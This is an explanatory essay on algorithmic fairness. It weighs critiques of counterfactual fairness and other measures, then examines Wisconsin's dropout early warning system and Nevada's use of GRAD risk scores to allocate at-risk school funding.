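In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of race or sex are part of what the category is. A causal graph instead represents race or sex as a prior trait that affects a person's schooling, income and dealings with the police. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, being Black in the United States partly consists of being treated in certain ways, so nobody can hold race fixed and remove the treatment, or change race and keep everything else about the person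 the same.

Suppose a court asks what a Black defendant's score would have been if he were white. If his skin had been lighter but his parents, street and school were the same, many people would still have treated him as Black. If those change too, it is no longer clear why the imagined person is him. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) make a related argument against counterfactual fairness in particular. According to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022), they conclude that the definition may need an "incoherent theory" of social categories.

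One reply is to imagine changing something smaller, such as what a decision-maker believes about a person's race. The person's life up to the decision then stays the same, so nobody has to imagine a different childhood. In a 2004 audit study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers made-up job applications, and those with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names. Orchestras have hidden musicians behind screens at auditions, and other researchers have compared traffic stops in daylight with stops after dark, when officers can't see drivers as well. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* cites studies like these as a way around the difficulty in some cases.

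This reply works well for a judge or an employer, but not for a score. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so changing a defendant's perceived race would not change the score. To find out how race affected the defendant's record, researchers would have to ask the same question about every officer, prosecutor and judge who helped create it. This is possible in principle if the groups differ only in how heavily the police watch them, as in the first version of the arrests example. But no single official's perception accounts for the effects of growing up poor. Names are also imperfect signals, since an employer may infer class from them as well as race.

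Another reply is to state which parts of a social category are changing. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, defends the definition he helped to write in 2017. He accepts that race has many aspects and that it isn't obvious how to change them all at once, but denies that this prevents any aspect of race from being a cause. (He also quotes a jibe that many statisticians who say otherwise have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which would prefer that race had no effect on SAT scores. This has no bearing on whether they are right.)

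Silva is right about the logic. A court can ask what a defendant's record would look like if the police had patrolled his neighbourhood as lightly as a richer one, and a school can ask how a girl would have done if her teachers had expected as much of her as of the boys. However, this replaces one test for race or sex with a list of narrower tests, and someone has to choose the list. That choice depends on which kinds of treatment people consider wrong, and a causal graph can't be used to decide that. The objection therefore makes it hard to interpret any single number as "the effect of race" unless researchers say what they are changing, and this applies to the direct and indirect effects estimated for Broward County.

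### What the criteria cost

Suppose the members of a college admissions committee disagree about how much diversity matters, but all of them want more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged group. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues proved that, for almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that meets one of several causal criteria will be worse in the eyes of every member than some other policy that admits no more students. The criteria are counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness and path-specific fairness. The theorem has several conditions:

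- The members agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They can disagree only about how to compare applicants from different groups.
- Each group includes some applicants worth admitting.
- Applicants' values to the college are spread out smoothly, with no large cluster at exactly the same value.
- For principal and path-specific fairness, the test compares people within a finite number of categories, such as income bands, and these categories contain members of every group.

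"Almost every" means that there are exceptions, but they are coincidences, like a dart landing on the exact centre of a board.

In the proof, if no other policy would be better in every committee member's view, the policy must admit the best applicants from each group. With two groups, the committee therefore chooses only two cut-offs, one for each group. Filling the available places imposes one condition on them. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two more by requiring the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. Two cut-offs can meet all three conditions only by coincidence.

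Full counterfactual fairness needs a separate theorem because it compares people who match on everything in the file, including race, and the result is often more extreme. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants for 50,000 college places. A third came from a disadvantaged group that had fewer educational opportunities and an average test score of 51, compared with 60 for everyone else. The college saw only race and test scores. The only counterfactually fair policy that fills the places is a lottery with equal chances for everyone.

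Because many things besides race affect test scores, the applicant with the best chance of admission might have had any score as a member of the other group. Counterfactual fairness requires the average chance of admission across those possible scores to equal the applicant's actual chance. Since nobody has a better chance, the average can be that high only if everyone in the other group has the same chance. The same argument, starting from a member of the other group, shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must have that chance too.

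The equations behind the simulation imply roughly these results:

| Policy | Admitted from the disadvantaged group | Admitted students who graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 31,000 |
| Top-scoring half of each group | 16,700 | 38,500 |
| Top 20,000 from the disadvantaged group and top 30,000 others | 20,000 | 37,700 |

The last policy beats the lottery on both counts, so every member of the committee would prefer it. The expanded version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper repeats the exercise with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Each of the five causal criteria it tested ruled out every policy that the committee could not improve on. Giving the college more information doesn't necessarily help. If it also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, a counterfactually fair policy could select people by age but still not by test score.

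The lottery result has an exception. If changing a person's race would move their score by the same fixed amount for everyone, the college can use cut-offs that differ by that amount. The arrests example and the Fair Add model of law school grades both work this way. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice, which is plausible, since discrimination probably harms some people much more than others. This means that simple models can make counterfactual fairness seem to require smaller sacrifices than it does.

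These critics would rather compare the results of policies directly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city that has $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents, at $5 a mile. The Black residents live farther from court on average. If the city maximises attendance, 730 more people get to court and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives them half of the rides, 710 more people get to court. The city can weigh the more equal split against 20 more missed court dates without imagining anyone as a different race.

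Defenders of causal criteria answer that the loss could be small, because the general theorem guarantees a better policy but not a much better one. They also argue that the theorem treats an alternative as available if it stays within the number of places, even if it is illegal. The better policies in the table use separate cut-offs by race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. The legal argument is only a partial defence, because a counterfactually fair formula that subtracts the effect of race also has to consider race.

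The best answer is that the result depends on which goals count. The imaginary committee cares only about graduates and diversity. Someone who also objects to race influencing admissions, whatever the results, can consistently prefer the lottery. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that people may value a fair process on principle, or because it builds trust and so leads to better results later. But they complain that supporters of formal definitions often haven't explained the ethical basis for them. That complaint is persuasive here, because few people would give up about 7,000 graduates for a process that ignores applicants' test scores.

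Silva avoids the lottery by distinguishing predictions from decisions. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of applicants' grades, then consider other aims, such as a minimum intake from some group, when it allocates places. He admits that the 2017 paper blurred this distinction. But if the college simply admits the applicants with the best predictions, any restrictions on the predictions will also apply to its decisions.

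He also questions whether a higher risk of failure should count so heavily against an applicant. Take two law school applicants with the same test score, one of whom has a disability that halves the time she can study. She would have scored higher without it, so a counterfactually fair prediction can rank her above the other applicant. But she will also have less time to study at law school and may be more likely to fail. Silva replies that institutions could bear more of the burden of failure, for example by making it easy to transfer to a more suitable course. For business loans, governments or charities could cover part of the risk. This is a reasonable answer for colleges and banks, but less so for bail, where crime victims bear part of the risk.

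### Is it just equal selection rates?

Demographic parity means that a predictor gives each result equally often in every group:

Pr(Ŷ = *y* | A = *a*) = Pr(Ŷ = *y* | A = *a*′)

For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal selection rates. It needs no causal model, but it can hurt people in every group. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes data, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients are above the 1.5% risk at which a test is worthwhile. Testing the riskiest 85% of each group would equalise the rates, but it would include white patients with a risk of 1% and exclude Asian patients with a risk of just under 2.5%.

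Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity. The first half of their argument is that counterfactual fairness leads to demographic parity. In the arrests example, the score 10U depends only on a person's conduct. If conduct has the same distribution in both groups, so does the score. Kusner and colleagues had already described this link, with conditions, in an appendix. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for Berkeley, assuming that no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables. Under that assumption, Berkeley's lower overall admission rate for women means that its decisions fail counterfactual fairness.

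A counterfactually fair rule can still label groups at different rates if it uses a background factor that is associated with group membership but not caused by it. Age is such a factor among defendants in Broward County. A rule that labels everyone under 25 as high-risk is counterfactually fair, but it labels a larger share of Black defendants as high-risk.

The second half of the argument runs in the other direction, starting with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter label its output the person's background factor, then use that factor as the prediction. Background factors stay the same when race changes, so the prediction does too. Silva objects that renaming a number doesn't make it a fact about the person that would have stayed the same if the person's race were different.

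An example shows what this can miss. A school teaches only music to its 100 girls and only maths to its 100 boys. Half the girls and half the boys are talented at music, and the rest at maths. Pupils do well in the final exam if they were taught the subject they are good at, and everyone who does well wins a prize.

| | Good at music | Good at maths |
|---|---|---|
| Girls, taught music | 50 win a prize | 50 do not |
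| Boys, taught maths | 50 do not | 50 win a prize |

Half of the girls and half of the boys win, so the prizes satisfy demographic parity. But if a musical girl had been a boy, she would have been taught maths and won nothing. All 200 pupils would have had the opposite result if their sex had been different, so the prizes are as far from counterfactual fairness as they could be. In another school that taught every pupil both subjects, half of each sex might also win without anyone's result depending on their sex, so the two schools' lists of winners could look the same.

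In Silva's more general version, a score measures how far a person is above or below their own group's average. It satisfies demographic parity if results follow the same bell curve around each group's average. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between people's actual results and the results they would have had in the other group, which is impossible to determine from data. If the correlation is 1, everyone would have the same score in either group, so the score is counterfactually fair. If it is 0.5, people one standard deviation above their own group's average would, on average, have been only half a standard deviation above the other group's.

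In the college simulation, too, the lottery and the policy of taking the top half of each group admit the same share of each group, but only the lottery is counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter accept that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone specifies the causal model in advance. Their claim is about people who are free to choose the model. So the two definitions differ, as Silva argues, but the weaker claim still matters in practice. If a regulator let a company supply its own causal model, the company could present any score with equal rates as counterfactually fair. The school could claim that its prizes reflect a fixed trait called "merit", and only someone who knew what it taught girls and boys could show that this was false.

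Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law school experiment. They compared their reconstructions of the 2017 predictors with two versions of rank matching, which move each student from a position within their own group to the same position in the whole population:

| Predictor | Typical error | Similar predictions across groups? |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.881 | No |
| Subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.908 | No |
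| Matching positions, assuming bell curves | 0.919 | Yes |
| Matching positions, with no such assumption | 0.921 | Yes |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.936 | Yes |

A law school that only wants similar predictions across groups would do better to match positions, which is also much quicker than inferring knowledge. However, when Rosenblatt and Witter picked 40 Black men at random, the two methods ranked the men very differently. This surprised the researchers, because they considered both methods fair under the same definitions. It is less surprising if Silva is right, because demographic parity determines how many people from each group get a given prediction, but not which people.

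### Castro's case against every popular measure

Castro thinks that researchers are wrong to look for a single measure at all. He gives examples to show that a fair rule can fail each popular measure and that an unfair rule can pass it:

| Measure | Fair rule that fails | Unfair rule that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | The court offers free anger counselling to people at high risk of violence, and more men than women get an offer they don't need. | The court denies bail using a lower bar for women, so that its mistakes are equally common for both sexes. |
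| Calibration | A bail score corrects for heavier policing of Black people, so Black defendants with low scores are rearrested more often than white ones. | A bail score ignores the heavier policing and exaggerates Black defendants' risk of reoffending. |
| Counterfactual fairness | An internship requires Spanish, which everyone had a chance to study but some applicants learned at home. | A bail score uses two traits that race doesn't affect, but police practices mean that the only innocent people it flags are Black. |

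The internship fails counterfactual fairness because an applicant who doesn't speak Spanish might have learned it at home if she had been Hispanic. Path-specific fairness can handle this case by permitting effects that pass through language skills. But someone first has to decide that the job really requires Spanish, which supports Castro's view that the definition can't settle the moral question by itself.

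His last example shows the danger of starting a causal model too late, rather than a flaw in counterfactual comparisons as such. In the example, the score considers legal knowledge and mischievousness, and police practices ensure that no white people with legal knowledge are ever scored. A model that starts when the defendant reaches court will miss this discrimination, but one that includes the police could detect it, because a Black defendant with legal knowledge would never have reached court if he had been white.

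Castro also wrongly claims that a counterfactually fair predictor can't use anything that race affects. The score 10X − 20A is counterfactually fair, yet it uses X, which race affects. His examples don't depend on this mistake.

More broadly, Castro objects that an institution can apply a rule equally when it should not apply that rule at all. If the police arrest one group far more often for the same conduct, detaining everyone who is likely to be rearrested is unfair, however evenly a court applies the rule. He would use the measures as warning signs, then argue about each use of a score on its merits.

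Narayanan (2025), who co-wrote the fairness textbook with Barocas and Hardt, takes a similar view further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He thinks fairness measures are at best diagnostics and should never be constraints. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Even then, locking people up for crimes they haven't committed might be wrong, and defendants might have no good way to challenge their scores. An algorithm can also treat every group alike and be useless. For example, one hiring tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

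Narayanan acknowledges that the search for bias has sometimes worked, as when Amazon abandoned a program for screening job applicants because it was biased by gender. Narayanan and Castro's approach is less helpful to a court that has already decided to use a risk score and must choose between two. The court would have to decide for itself which differences between groups matter and how much accuracy to give up to reduce them.

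## From dropout warnings to school money in Wisconsin and Nevada

Schools usually use risk scores to decide whom to help, not whom to punish. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal survey in which about half of schools had an early warning system for dropouts by 2015. Teachers and counsellors normally decide how to respond to a warning. They did so in Wisconsin for a decade, and researchers have studied the results closely. Nevada went further in 2023 and used a dropout score to divide up state money.

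### Wisconsin's warnings

In 2011 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to help struggling districts raise their graduation rates. Governor Scott Walker instead cut state school funding by nearly $800 million, and the department looked for a cheaper solution. In 2012 it began piloting its Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS. This account comes from The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, which summarises its 2023 investigation.

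DEWS used more than 40 facts about each middle school pupil and their school, including test scores, attendance, discipline, race, sex, family income and school size. Machine-learning models trained on five earlier cohorts used these facts to estimate the pupil's probability of graduating on time, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. DEWS labeled pupils high-risk if that whole range was below 78.5%, low-risk if it was all above 78.5%, and moderate otherwise. About 11% of pupils were high-risk and 6% moderate.

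School staff could look up the labels on a state website, and staff in about two thirds of districts did so each year. The department recommended starting with the high-risk pupils. But it gave schools no firm guidance on how to act on a score and did not systematically record how schools responded, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). One superintendent told The Markup that officials had given her district the data and said to figure it out.

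### False alarms

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. It was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about white pupils, and the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

The three-quarters figure is less damning than it sounds. Pupils were labelled high-risk if their estimated chance of graduating was below about 75%, so many of them would have graduated even if every estimate had been right. Perdomo and colleagues found that just under 70% of high-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with nearly 97% of low-risk pupils. High-risk pupils were therefore about ten times as likely as low-risk pupils not to graduate on time.

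The racial difference is harder to interpret. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. The scores understated pupils' chances, especially for white pupils. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35 and other pupils around 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put white pupils ahead of others who were equally likely to drop out.

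The Markup found too many warnings about Black and Hispanic pupils, while Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores gave non-white pupils too little priority. Both findings can be true because the groups had different base rates, as in the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over Broward County. In one recent year, 94% of white pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic pupils and 71% of Black pupils. If The Markup counted false alarms as a share of the pupils who graduated, its finding could hold even if the scores underestimated white pupils' chances of graduating by more than other pupils'.

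Which problem is worse depends on whether the label led to help or harm. Pupils told The Markup that the label was stigmatising and discouraging, and middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a programme that sent disruptive children to a separate classroom.

### Did the warnings raise graduation rates?

Perdomo and colleagues answered this question by comparing pupils just above and just below a cut-off, much as Stevenson and Doleac had done with Virginia's sentencing score. The 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of the high-risk cut-off were nearly alike, but some were labelled high risk and the others moderate risk.

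The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the data are also compatible with no gain. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2 points, which could also be due to chance. A gain of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

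The Markup, which saw these findings before publication, overstated them when it reported that DEWS had no effect on the pupils it labeled high-risk. The findings don't rule out an effect of zero, but they don't establish that the effect was zero either. The comparison is also fairly narrow. It covers only pupils near the cutoff and compares one label with another, so it doesn't show how Wisconsin's pupils would have fared without DEWS.

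Evidence from elsewhere is not much more encouraging. In a federal trial, researchers randomly chose about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the system had no measurable effect on suspensions or the share of pupils with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

### Predicting from the school alone

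Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores in the first place. They trained one model on everything in the records and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They then looked at the riskiest 11% of pupils according to each:

| | All facts | School and district facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
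| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The individual model finds 39 pupils in every 100 who will not graduate on time, and the school model finds 32. The researchers argue that this gap doesn't matter for targeting help. If tutoring raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone with that much room to improve, tutoring either group produces the same number of extra graduates. The school model is also cheaper and easier to explain, and it suits help that only a whole school can receive, such as smaller classes.

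The weak point is the assumption that help works equally well for everyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. As the earlier example of Anna and Cara shows, two pupils at high risk can gain different amounts from support. The researchers suggest that the school model's group might respond better because its members are closer to graduating, but they have no direct evidence of this. Their method also gives every pupil in the same environment the same score, so it misses struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of pupils fell outside its riskiest group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

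Predicting dropout from students' schools works in Wisconsin because the state is so segregated by income. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. The researchers warn against assuming it would work in a place like New York City. They think the main obstacle in Wisconsin is finding help that works, since identifying who needs it is already fairly easy.

The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to district administrators, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) said it was pausing DEWS to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs.

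### Why Nevada dropped free lunches

Nevada used its score to allocate school funding. The formula the state adopted in 2019 gave schools extra money for at-risk pupils, at first defined as all those eligible for free or reduced-price lunches. Many states use lunch eligibility as a stand-in for poverty, but it has become unreliable. Federal rules let a school offer subsidised meals to all its pupils once a certain share of them qualify, and that share recently fell from 40% to 25%, as Lieberman (2024) explains in *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding*. By 2023–24, 82% of Nevada's pupils were eligible, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, WestEd's study of the scheme (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025). A measure that includes so many pupils can't do much to direct money to the neediest.

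Schools received only $303 for each at-risk pupil under the old system. Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent in the state's education department, told Lieberman that schools couldn't provide any meaningful service for $200 a pupil. Every district in Nevada already kept its records in Infinite Campus's software, which produced a GRAD score for each pupil, so the department had a possible replacement for the old system.

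### How a GRAD score becomes money

The calculation has seven steps:

1. The software collects 70 to 75 facts about a pupil from the current school year and the previous one. They cover attendance, behaviour, coursework and stability, which includes changes of school or address.
2. It compares the pupil with others in the same school, district, postal code and state. For example, it calculates how far the pupil's grades are from the state average.
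3. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that the pupil will fail to stay on course to graduate.
4. The software converts this probability into a score from 50 to 150, where lower scores mean greater risk.
5. On or around 1 October, the state finds the score that separates the lowest fifth of pupils statewide from the rest. It then counts the pupils in each district at or below that score.
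6. It removes English learners and pupils in special education, because they already bring their schools other, usually larger, sums.
7. It multiplies the base funding for every pupil by 0.35 and pays that amount for each pupil still on the list. In fiscal 2025 the base was $9,414, so each at-risk pupil brought an extra $3,294.

The model in the third step consists of many small decision trees that each sort pupils by a few yes-or-no questions. Together, the trees let the same fact count differently for different pupils. Infinite Campus' *Understanding the GRAD Score*, a presentation to Nevada officials, gives the example of missing five days in a row, which may be a warning sign for a pupil with low grades but not for one with high grades. One of the strongest inputs combines unexcused absences with how often a parent or guardian logs in to the school's website. Lunch eligibility is another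 strong input, so family income still affects the score. The first year's inputs also included race, sex and country of birth, which the company later removed.

*Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019), a paper by the company's own researchers, describes a version of the model trained to predict bad outcomes that included being expelled or held back a year as well as dropping out. A warning about a pupil who repeated a year and then graduated would therefore count as correct, although people often describe the score as a forecast of who will never finish school.

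Because of the conversion in the fourth step, ten points near the bottom of the scale represent a much larger difference in probability than ten points near the top. Charlie Kratsch, the company's founder, avoided a scale from 0 to 100 because he didn't want people to read a 75 as a 75% chance of graduating. The conversion doesn't affect the funding, because it leaves pupils in the same order.

The sixth step greatly reduces the count. Nevada has about 485,000 pupils, so the lowest fifth should contain about 97,000, but only about 63,000 counted for at-risk money in the first year. Tanner and colleagues found that, in 2023–24, 21% of the pupils in the lowest fifth were English learners and 20% were in special education. Those two groups would explain most of the difference.

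### What the accuracy figure means

Infinite Campus reports that the GRAD score has an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.947. This means that if two past pupils are chosen at random, one who had a bad outcome and one who stayed on course and graduated, the score rates the first as higher risk 94.7% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. DEWS achieved 80% by the same measure.

AUC measures only how well a score ranks people, so it doesn't mean that the score is right about 95% of pupils. It also doesn't depend on any cut-off, so it can't show how many of the pupils below Nevada's line would have failed to graduate, or whether the line is in the right place.

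The company's published test was also easier than the task Nevada set. Christie and colleagues tested an earlier version on records of complete school years and got an AUC of 0.941. They counted a warning as correct if the bad outcome occurred later or in that same year. A pupil who stopped attending in January and dropped out in May would have left plenty of evidence in that year's record. Nevada takes its scores a few weeks into the school year, when the software must rely more on the previous year's data.

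Accuracy also varies with age. In the 2019 test, the AUC was 0.953 for pupils in their last year of high school and 0.896 for those in sixth grade, and younger children had no score. The company released a separate model for them in 2020, but it has fewer records to learn from because a child who was in first grade when a district began using the software may not have finished school yet. Jason Goudie, the finance chief of the Clark County School District, which includes Las Vegas, said that elementary pupils' scores were typically very low. He worried that following the scores strictly would send virtually all the money to elementary schools.

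### Why the count fell

The number of pupils classified as at-risk dropped from more than 270,000 in 2022 to fewer than 65,000 under the new system, according to *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a 2024 New York Times article reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. (Lieberman gives 288,000 and 63,000.) The article reports that the AI system calculated that the state's earlier estimate had been far too high.

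The drop in the count came more from the state's decision to define at-risk as the lowest fifth than from the algorithm that ranked the pupils. That definition limited the count to about 97,000 pupils, and the limit would have been the same if the state had ranked pupils by family income or chosen them at random. *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024), a critique by the research organisation New America, similarly points out that pupils' needs had not changed overnight. A stricter measure of poverty would also have cut the count sharply, since by Lieberman's estimate only about 80,000 school-age children in Nevada live below the poverty line.

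The algorithm determined which pupils stayed on the list. Of the pupils in the lowest fifth, 96% were eligible for subsidised lunches, the old standard for poverty. The new group was therefore much smaller than the old one and drawn almost entirely from it.

Peterson said that schools now received about $2,900 for each at-risk pupil, up from $303. If these figures are comparable, the total grew from about $80 million to almost $190 million. Dividing the old total among fewer pupils would have roughly quadrupled the amount for each, and the rest of the nearly tenfold increase came from additional money. State leaders could therefore truthfully say that overall funding had not fallen, even though many schools lost money they had relied on.

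### Who gained and who lost

Because each at-risk pupil now brought in nearly ten times as much money, a school's funding rose if it kept more than about a tenth of its previous at-risk count. The Carson City district's count fell by more than 2,000, but it still gained money. It used the increase to create a position at each school to help children struggling with their work or behaviour.

At Mater Academy, a group of three charter schools in the Las Vegas area with many poor pupils, the number of pupils counted as at risk fell from well over 2,000 to 70. At the reported rates, its at-risk money would have fallen from more than $600,000 to about $200,000. Its director, Renee Fairless, considered cutting after-school tutoring and subsidised college classes. At a campus of Somerset Academy in Henderson, more than 250 children came from low-income families and about a dozen were homeless, but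 none counted as at risk.

Fairless complained that the state was punishing her for the extra work that helps poor children succeed. Coston and colleagues identified a similar problem in scores trained on people who got help. If tutoring and food parcels keep Mater's pupils attending and passing, their records make them look unlikely to drop out, and the school loses the money that pays for both. Nobody seems to have measured how much of Mater's loss this explains. Its pupils might also have been less likely to drop out than other poor children for reasons unrelated to the school.

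Record-keeping is another possible reason for differences between schools. Dusty Casey runs Oasis Academy, a charter school where only three of almost 800 pupils counted as at risk. He suspected that his staff were not entering everything the software uses, such as detentions. Nathaniel Budijono, a data scientist at Infinite Campus, told him that the company had no control over what schools entered and that poor data would lead to worse predictions. The model counts bad behaviour but not good behaviour, so a school that records every incident may get more money than one that has identical pupils but records fewer of them.

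Nevada bases each year's payments on the previous October's count, and all three of Casey's at-risk pupils had left by the time the money arrived. Tanner and colleagues found that the statewide total was fairly stable from year to year, but many pupils moved on or off the list, mostly because their scores had changed. Large districts can absorb this turnover more easily than a school with three eligible pupils.

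The department replies that districts may spend the money on any current pupil at or below the cut-off. But in practice, Goudie said, schools use it for classes and tutoring open to everyone, and he knew of no principal who helped only the pupils in the lowest fifth. The individual scores therefore serve mainly to decide how much each school gets, and a model based on schools might do that equally well. Nevada used to give extra money to whole schools with many English learners or at-risk pupils, through programmes called Zoom and Victory. Jim McIntosh, a member of the state's Commission on School Funding, recalled early reports of progress in those schools. But nobody has repeated the Wisconsin comparison with Nevada's data.

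### Where the 20% line came from

Infinite Campus's software initially puts the lowest 5% of pupils in a high-risk band and the next 15% in a medium-risk band. Nevada funds both bands. The Nevada Department of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Commission Meeting* (2024) record that members of the funding commission pressed officials in February 2024 to explain why.

Peterson said the 20% line was essentially "off the shelf", but that the department had kept it because it matched local data. She also cited a rule of thumb in education that ordinary teaching should be enough for about 80% of pupils. Matthew Schaaf, who manages the product for Infinite Campus, said the bands were only a starting point based on national statistics and that any district could change them.

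The software's medium-risk band ends at the 20th percentile by definition, so the pupils at medium or high risk always make up 20% of the total. Punam Mathur, a commission member, understood that the state had asked for every pupil in those two groups and that they happened to make up 20%. Paul Johnson, another member, observed that there would always be a lowest fifth, however many pupils graduated.

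Officials also found it reassuring that about 19% of Nevada's pupils fail to graduate on time, close to the 20% considered at risk. Mark Mathers, the finance chief of the Washoe County schools, called this a "fallacious correlation". He argued that if 20% of pupils are at risk and 20% don't graduate, the help has achieved nothing. Peterson reasonably replied that the funding had only just begun. A better objection is that the two percentages can match without describing the same pupils. In Wisconsin, 11% of pupils were labelled high-risk and about 10% failed to graduate on time, but most of those with the label graduated.

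Johnson and Mathers suspected that the department had set the line to fit the budget. Beau Bennett, a funding specialist at the department, had told them that including more pupils would reduce the money for each and move the state further from the funding weight its consultants had recommended. Mathers thought this was backwards, because the state should first work out how many pupils are at risk and then how to pay for them. Most likely, the line began as a product default and the department kept it partly because it suited the budget. Nobody at the meeting presented evidence that pupils just below the line needed help much more than those just above it, and the chair asked Infinite Campus to look for such evidence.

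There is still a case for a narrow group when money is short. Goudie pointed out that if it costs $5,000 to get a pupil back on track, giving schools $2,000 per pupil for a larger group might not help any of those pupils. Johnson preferred to include too many pupils at first, because it would be hard to get more money later.

The department can't change the cutoff on its own, because the legislature set it at the lowest fifth in a 2023 law. Mathers objected that a fixed share can't account for events such as the pandemic, which might put far more than a fifth of children at risk. A cutoff at a fixed score could account for them. Budijono confirmed that a given GRAD score represents the same probability in every school and state, so Nevada could fund every pupil with, say, at least a 30% risk of not graduating. The cost would then rise in years when more pupils were at risk, unless the state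 paid less for each one.

New America and David Knight, a school finance researcher at the University of Washington, would prefer a sliding scale. In the first year, a pupil with a score of 72 brought a school about $3,000 and a pupil with a score of 73 brought nothing, although the two were almost equally likely to graduate. A sliding scale would remove that jump, but the state would have to decide how much each score should bring. Knight told Lieberman there is no research on how much more it costs to educate a pupil with a score of 72 than one with a different score.

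## Was Nevada's score discriminatory?

In January 2024, Nevada's Commission on School Funding received a letter from Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group critical of the new formula. The letter relayed an unnamed principal's report that a boy had brought his school at-risk money while a girl with identical risk factors had not. According to the letter, some schools did not know what the factors were, so the principal may have missed a difference between the two pupils. But the report is plausible because sex was an input to the GRAD score at the time. Girls graduate more often than boys, so the model would probably have rated a girl as slightly more likely to graduate than a boy with the same record.

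### Taking race and sex out of the model

The score also used race as an input. At the commission's February meeting, David Jensen, a school superintendent, asked why Nevada should use race or ethnicity to decide who was at risk, and suggested that the state "uncheck that box". Matthew Schaaf of Infinite Campus replied that race and sex were predictive "in a very small degree", according to the Nevada Department of Education's minutes. He said the company would try leaving them out when it retrained the model for release that July, and would check the effect on AUC, a measure of how well the score ranks pupils. Guy Hobbs, the commission's chair, considered this mainly a legal question. He understood that state officials were still checking whether the inputs were lawful, although schools were already receiving money based on the score. Infinite Campus later removed race, sex and country of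 birth.

An input that adds little to prediction can have a large effect on a school's funding. Suppose being a girl raised a pupil's score by one point. Ignoring sex would hardly change the AUC, because most pairs of pupils are much more than a point apart. But under the first year's cut-off of 72, a boy who scored 72 brought his school about $3,000, while a girl with the same record would have scored 73 and brought nothing. The company's defence and the principal's complaint could therefore both be right.

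Without race and sex as inputs, the model satisfies fairness through unawareness for those attributes. This test is the easiest to apply because it requires only a list of the inputs. The company told the commission publicly whether race and sex were on that list. Removing sex also deals with the principal's complaint, since two pupils who match on every remaining input now get the same score.

The remaining inputs still carry information about race, because they include comparisons with nearby pupils. Suppose a girl's grade average is 2.5, which is 0.3 above the average for her postal code and 0.4 below the average for the state. The postal code's average must then be 2.2 and the state's 2.9, so these comparisons show that she lives in an area with low grades, even if her postal code is not an input. Comparisons of attendance and behaviour reveal more about the area, and where housing is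 segregated, they also reveal something about her race.

This could raise or lower Black pupils' scores. A 2.5 looks better next to weaker classmates, but living in an area where many pupils drop out may itself be a warning sign. Dusty Casey, the charter school leader on the commission, had the related worry that a pupil's score depends partly on nearby pupils, while the cut-off applies to the whole state.

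Peer comparisons reveal much less about students' sex than about their race, because most schools and neighbourhoods have similar numbers of boys and girls. Grades and behaviour records give some clues, but removing sex from the inputs probably took more information out of the model than removing race did.

### Who was in the lowest fifth

In October 2025, Tanner and colleagues published the share of each group that the GRAD score placed in the lowest fifth:

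| Group | Share designated at risk |
|---|---|
| Black | 46% |
| Hispanic | 23% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 23% |
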